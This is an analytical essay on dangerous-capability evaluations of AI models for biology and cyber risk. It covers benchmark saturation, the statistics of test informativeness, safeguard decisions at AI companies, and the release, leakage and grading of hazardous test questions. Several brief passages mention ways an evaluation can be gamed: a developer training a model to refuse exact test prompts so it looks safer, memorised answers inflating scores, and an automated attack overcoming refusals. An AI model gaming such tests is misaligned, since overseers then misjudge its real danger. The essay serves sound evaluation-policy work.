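Developers still have to choose a model's safeguards before anyone can run an eight-week trial on it. According to METR, developers could until recently use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger, because models scored below experts. Models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks, so the scores no longer help rule out danger.

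Probability explains why a test can lose its value in this way. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result should change an evaluator's opinion:

likelihood ratio = P(result | dangerous model) / P(result | harmless model)

As a made-up example, suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would beat the experts on some test. A harmless model is then 18 times as likely as a dangerous one to lose to the experts, so losing is strong evidence that a model is harmless. Now suppose that models improve at biology generally, and 90% of harmless ones beat the experts too. Beating the experts is then almost no evidence either way, because dangerous models do it only slightly more often. The best models now outscore every virologist who took VCT, so another model that does the same gives a developer little new information about danger.

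*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), Epoch AI's analysis of developers' biological tests, finds that public benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that the leading models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. It also finds that the benchmarks' implications for risk are uncertain. According to *AI and biological risk*, Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than WMDP because it tests the practical knowledge involved in making pathogens. They also say that existing evaluations do not fully address the most sceptical views of the danger. One such view is that answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. The Active Site trial later addressed this view, and its result gave the sceptics some support.

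Some questions in a saturated test may still be useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined this for RAND with item response theory, which estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that a question provides about ability is *a*²P(1 − P). It is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. At a 98% chance, the question provides about a thirteenth as much.

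Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer provide much information, but a group of harder ones still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An average over a whole benchmark can hide these gains, because improving on only the hardest tenth of the questions barely changes a model's total score.

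### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how developers act once scores are high. The company applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and did not say that Opus 4 was such a model. Epoch AI quotes its explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

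Participants in the Active Site trial used Opus 4, among other models, so the trial is a partial check on that decision. It found no large benefit to novices, which suggests that beginners posed less danger than Anthropic had to allow for. This does not show that the precaution was a mistake, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, did not test people with some laboratory training, and produced its results nine months after the company had to decide.

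Anthropic had also run its own uplift trial of Opus 4, on planning and acquiring a biological weapon. The company set its threshold for significant risk at a fivefold uplift, and *AI and biological risk* reports Epoch AI's criticism that it is unclear where this figure came from. Such a threshold is also impossible to reach if people without a model score more than 20% on a test, because even a perfect score would be less than five times theirs. A developer can avoid this problem by also setting a limit on the absolute score.

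Developers have taken the same precautionary approach in more recent decisions. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to Level 3 because it could plausibly help people with basic training work towards known biological weapons. The company judged that the model did not reach its next threshold, which covers help to experts and new kinds of weapon. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, and has since put GPT-6.2 Astra there too.

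These lower thresholds are now much less useful for comparing new models, since the leading ones from both companies already trigger the safeguards. Evaluators now need to determine whether each new model has reached the next level. Question sets are poorly suited to this because few people can write or check questions about weapons that do not exist yet. METR expects trials of expert teams to be harder too, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

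Novice trials could become routine. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimate of $0.4 million for VCT and a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology benchmarks. Time is a greater obstacle than cost, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it controls.

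This is a sensible plan for models that companies run on their own computers, if the risk in the intervening months is tolerable. It works much less well for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. METR also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good classifiers take months to develop and more practice should reduce false alarms.

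### Whole tasks in computer security

In computer security, an evaluator can often test the dangerous activity itself. A model can attack a simulated company network from start to finish without harming anyone, and software can check whether the model got in. The evaluator doesn't have to recruit a novice to carry out the model's advice or wait days for cells to grow.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported such a test in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Once a model has done this, a developer learns little by asking it multiple-choice questions about how attackers get into networks. A cyber question set such as WMDP's is still useful for quick comparisons and research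 on unlearning, but it is less useful for judging what the strongest models can do.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Evaluators can correct the error, add defenders and rerun the test on the next model within days. To make the laboratory trial more realistic, Active Site would have to recruit another group of novices and give them more than eight weeks, and it still could not let them work with a dangerous virus.

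## Writing, guarding and releasing the questions

Anyone who writes a test of hazardous knowledge has to decide who may see it. Li and colleagues released WMDP publicly, while SecureBio gives VCT and BioTIER only to organisations that request them and meet its conditions. Outsiders can check and improve an open test more easily, but it also shows readers which knowledge specialists consider dangerous, and its questions can end up in the training data for new models.

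### Three release decisions

Before releasing WMDP, Li and colleagues asked specialists to flag any question they considered sensitive, and immediately dropped every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked each question in those fields. Outside lawyers also reviewed the publication under two sets of US export rules, which cover technical information as well as goods. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations apply to military items, and the Export Administration Regulations apply mainly to items with both civilian and military uses.

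The lawyers could establish only that publication was legal. The specialists had to judge whether it was safe, and dropping every flagged question made the screening cautious. But they judged questions one at a time, and a collection can reveal more than any single question in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's risk questionnaire that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and checking questions individually does little to reduce that risk.

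SecureBio set narrower terms for VCT. According to the project's website, *Virology Capabilities Test*, any organisation with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety can request the questions free of charge, subject to export restrictions. Model developers, universities and government agencies can apply, but private individuals cannot. SecureBio also requires an application for BioTIER, which it offers to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers.

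| Test | Who can get the questions | What anyone can read |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Anyone | All 3,668 questions and their answers |
| VCT | Organisations with a relevant track record | Example questions, methods and scores |
| BioTIER | AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers | Descriptions of every theme, nine example prompts and refusal rates |

The tests also differ in what a leak would reveal. Li and colleagues drew many of WMDP's biology questions from open-access papers, so most of the facts were already public. VCT's answer key would reveal more because it contains expert advice that is hard to find by searching the web. BioTIER has no answer key, so a leak of its prompts would reveal what an attacker might ask but not the answers.

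### The case for publishing

Researchers found many of WMDP's faults because they could read the questions. People at Google DeepMind and OpenAI pointed out items with little potential for misuse, and O'Brien and colleagues found how often the longest option was correct. Publishing the questions also helps people who build safeguards, which was one of Li and colleagues' reasons for doing so.

Secrecy can also stop mistakes from being found. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2018) describes the discovery of an apparently new type of botulinum toxin in 2013. The discoverers reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it and got permission to publish without the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from potential attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that could have checked the claim or worked on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received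 samples, they found that the toxin was less unusual than reported and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

Errors in an answer key could go uncorrected for the same reason, although sharing a test on request reduces the problem. Justen ran VCT on dozens of models, and several developers have reported scores on it. But SecureBio wrote the test and decides who may examine it, so a capable critic without an institution or track record might never see the questions, whereas anyone can look for errors in WMDP.

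### Information hazards

Li and colleagues cite Lewis and colleagues and a paper on the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, to explain why they avoided writing a dangerous dataset. Scientists had assembled the virus from manufactured DNA and published their methods. Esvelt (2018) points out in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that journalists then spelled out the implications, which efficiently spread information that someone could use to cause harm. Their coverage told a much larger audience why the methods mattered.

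Even if every answer is already in a published paper, readers could learn from a question set which papers specialists worry about. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the 1920s, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. Al-Qaeda later began a biological weapons programme after noticing American concern about bioterrorism.

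These examples support only part of the case against publishing questions. Japan and al-Qaeda learned that biological weapons might be worth having, and that idea is now so widely known that one more benchmark can hardly spread it further. A benchmark could still help someone who already has the idea by narrowing down what to study, especially if the topics are hard to find. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous projects to puzzles, in which the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous one to publish. By that comparison, a question based on a well-known paper is less hazardous because it reveals a piece that is easy to find.

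The risk of publishing easy pieces also depends on the likely attackers. A small number of sophisticated attackers probably know these pieces already, so publishing them does little harm and helps defenders. But if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never have found even an easy piece. This second concern is stronger with language models, because their developers worry about giving unskilled people abilities they lack. An argument for openness that was convincing when only well-funded programmes could use the information may therefore be weaker now.

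Publishing is also hard to reverse. When Li and colleagues revised WMDP, they could replace its files but could not retrieve the copies people had downloaded. Those copies did no damage, because the biology questions removed in the revision were too harmless. Had the questions been too dangerous, withdrawing them might have made matters worse, since Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy draw attention to the information. SecureBio can still choose whether to publish VCT or keep it restricted, a choice that Li and colleagues no longer have with WMDP.

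Proxy questions stop short of the most dangerous knowledge. This is consistent with the advice in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard when demonstrating a weakness. The team that synthesised horsepox virus gave proof that the synthesis was possible as one benefit of its work, but *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects this reasoning because it would justify creating new pandemic risks merely to show that they exist.

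### Leaked questions and misleading scores

A model that saw the questions and answers during training may remember them. If it has memorised a share *m* of a test and would otherwise get a share *a* of the questions right, its expected score is

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

Memorising the answers to a fifth of a test would raise a model's score from 40% to 52%. Li and colleagues warn that WMDP's biology questions may overrepresent memorised facts, because the source papers were probably in the models' training data. This is a smaller problem than leaked questions, because a model that learned a hazardous fact from a paper has the knowledge WMDP is meant to measure, while one that memorised a test answer may be unable to apply it to anything else.

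Leaks can also make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. On WMDP or VCT, memorised answers make a model seem more knowledgeable, so a developer that relies on the score may add unnecessary safeguards. On BioTIER, a developer could train its model to refuse the exact test prompts, which would make the model look safer than it is. The same could happen if a developer used WMDP's questions to choose which facts to unlearn. Secrecy therefore matters most when a leak would produce a result that benefits the developer. This is a strong argument for restricting refusal tests, even if their prompts contain little hazardous information.

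SecureBio sets out its precautions in its principles for model assessment. It adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make copies of a test easier to find, and looks for tasks that have leaked. When it runs tests for a developer, it keeps the solutions to itself and reports only summary results, so the developer cannot see which tasks its model failed and train it to do better on them.

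SecureBio also keeps a hold-out set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared tasks has probably seen them or something very similar. This method can catch a large leak but may miss a small one. If a test had 300 shared questions and 100 held-out ones of equal difficulty, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the 12-point gap in the example above would be suspicious. A model that had memorised only 5% of the shared questions would show a gap of about three points, which is too small to notice.

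These precautions still require some trust in the developer. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions, including any held-out ones, to the developer's computers. An outsider would find it hard to prove that a developer had broken SecureBio's rule against training on its tests. Withholding the answers helps, because the developer would have to work them out itself.

A test could also teach a model the skills it is meant to measure. In an information sheet for people who write questions about practical laboratory work, SecureBio says that the test is "explicitly NOT meant as a training set" and bars them from drafting with language models, since a company might collect the drafts and train on them. A few hundred questions would probably not teach a model much virology by themselves, but a developer could do more harm by using them to decide what other training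 data to collect.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

Evaluators also have to decide how much of their methods and results to publish. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for information from biological safety tests, based on discussions among experts and its member companies.

| Tier | Who may see the information | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations, plus full methods and results for public benchmarks |
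| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed threat models and methods, ways of enhancing a model's performance, and detailed interpretation of the results |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of specialised training data, and private question sets |

Tier 1 also includes an example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. The Forum would normally put VCT's full question set in Tier 3, but it allows wider sharing within trusted networks where this is useful. SecureBio's terms are close to that exception.

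The tiers also help explain why Marshall and colleagues describe every theme in the BioTIER benchmark but do not say which one safeguards handled worst. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. A list of dangerous themes is fairly general, but readers could learn from the name of this theme where almost any model was likely to help them. The Forum recommends keeping such weaknesses private until the developer has fixed them or a set time has passed, for example 12 months. But this secrecy prevents most outsiders from checking whether a developer has fixed the weakness.

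BioTIER's public ranking is harder to justify on security grounds because it names the models that refuse least. The Forum warns against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models but accepts naming those that are already public, which seems reasonable here. The most permissive model answered 95% of the hazardous prompts by itself, and querying five more models raised the total only to 97.5%. Someone looking for a permissive model could probably find one without the ranking, and the ranking puts pressure on developers to improve.

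A weakness of the tiers is that they keep the most debatable part of an evaluation from the public. The Forum would publish a model's score and a general risk level, but share the detailed reasoning that connects them only within trusted networks. For VCT and WMDP, that reasoning needs the most scrutiny. Some of it would reveal a route to a weapon, but much of it concerns statistics, comparison groups and what a benchmark leaves out, which a developer could discuss openly.

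How much researchers disclose also depends on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they may publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because there is less to hide and partly because outsiders need to check the claim. This is sensible, but readers will then learn most about the tests with reassuring results. If a developer that usually publishes details suddenly stops, that may also be a sign that it has found a dangerous ability.

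Many experts wanted to publish the methods that evaluators use to improve a model's performance, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into obtaining it. Others worried that the methods would help attackers. The Forum put the details in Tier 2 and suggested that evaluators publish general information instead, such as the number of hours they spent.

### Who decides what is hazardous

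Official lists settle only some of these decisions. BioTIER labels 174 of its 398 hazardous prompts (44%) as involving agents on US and international control lists. Its writers had to rely on their own judgement for the rest. Marshall and colleagues developed their categories with several outside organisations, but acknowledge that judgements about risk thresholds are partly subjective.

Experts disagree, for example, about how models should handle historical bioweapons programmes. Li and colleagues write that developers could safely remove knowledge of these programmes because it contributes little to medicine or defence. Marshall and colleagues restrict the technical details but say that models should always answer questions about the programmes' history and politics. A historian or diplomat would have good reason to prefer the second policy. Li and colleagues considered mainly the loss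 to biology, which shows how the choice of experts can affect what is restricted.

SecureBio uses its BioTIER categories to determine which refusals count as correct, and BioTIER's refusal set to decide what to remove from its public reports. It may also consult academics, civil society and governments when deciding what to remove, and it promises to say if a removal materially affects its conclusions. Still, if the categories are too broad, they could both make a cautious model look good and keep useful evidence out of a report.

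Question writers take on some risk, because their names could identify them as sources of dangerous expertise. SecureBio promises in its information sheet to separate each question from its author's name. Writers are paid for each completed question and can choose to be anonymous or acknowledged, and those who contribute extensively may become co-authors. Marshall and colleagues also thank their outside experts without naming them. Anonymity protects the writers but makes it harder for the public to judge whose views of danger the test reflects.

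Writers also have an interest in what happens to their questions. The information sheet says that SecureBio may publish all, part or none of the test, or give conditional access, and that the underlying data will "remain partitioned" from model developers. The sheet does not name VCT, but the project closely resembles it. If it is VCT, the assurance about developers is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's offer to share the dataset with them on request. A clearer agreement would specify which kinds of organisation might receive the questions and whether SecureBio would ask writers again before widening access.

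### Models' answers as hazardous material

For some tests, the models' answers are more sensitive than the questions. An answer to a WMDP question can be a single letter, which is harmless to store, but BioTIER requires full replies. Its first round of tests ran 398 hazardous prompts ten times on each of 52 models, producing about 207,000 replies. The most permissive model alone gave more than 3,700 replies containing the requested information.

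Many of these replies may be wrong, which limits their value to an attacker. Marshall and colleagues plan to score the quality of the answers, which would make the benchmark much more informative. But an attacker who obtained the scores could tell which advice experts had judged to be good, so evaluators would have to guard the scores as carefully as the replies.

Grading can spread the material as well. An evaluator who grades replies with commercial models, as Marshall and colleagues did, sends one company's hazardous output to other companies. A grading model on the evaluator's own computers would avoid this, though it might be less accurate.

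The Forum's tiers have no separate category for models' answers. An evaluator could treat the most dangerous answers as Tier 3 material, since they reveal a specific weakness, and publish only how many there were. In 2024, Li and colleagues printed only the opening of each answer, which was enough to show that an automated attack had overcome a model's refusals.

### Developers testing their own models

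Restricted tests make it easier for developers to judge their own models without effective scrutiny, because outsiders can check very little when one company writes the questions, runs the test and interprets the score. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case that calls it unethical to use secrecy to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. An AI company with a product to launch could have similar motives for calling a disappointing test too sensitive to publish.

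Developers also use tests made by others. Ho and Berg found that the three most common benchmarks in developers' biological evaluations, which include VCT and parts of LAB-Bench, have public descriptions, so outsiders know how the questions work and can examine examples. But SecureBio describes three of its newer tests, including World-Class Biology and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, as non-public. As older benchmarks become too easy for the leading models, evaluators will depend more on tests that few outsiders can inspect.

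Independent organisations can provide some of the missing scrutiny, but they often need the industry's money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists VCT among the benchmarks it supported through the AI Safety Fund. Several AI companies also helped fund the development of BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues state that no funder had a role in the prompts, the analysis or the writing. That protects the results of an individual study, but an evaluator may still be reluctant to upset the companies that provide its funding and access to unreleased models.

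A public authority could use the same tests without depending on developers for money. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Over three years, the consortium will build tests such as VCT into the Commission's assessment framework, develop new ones and measure how human experts perform on them. The new tests may be the most valuable part, because developers can already request VCT and could prepare their models for its questions before a regulator used it.
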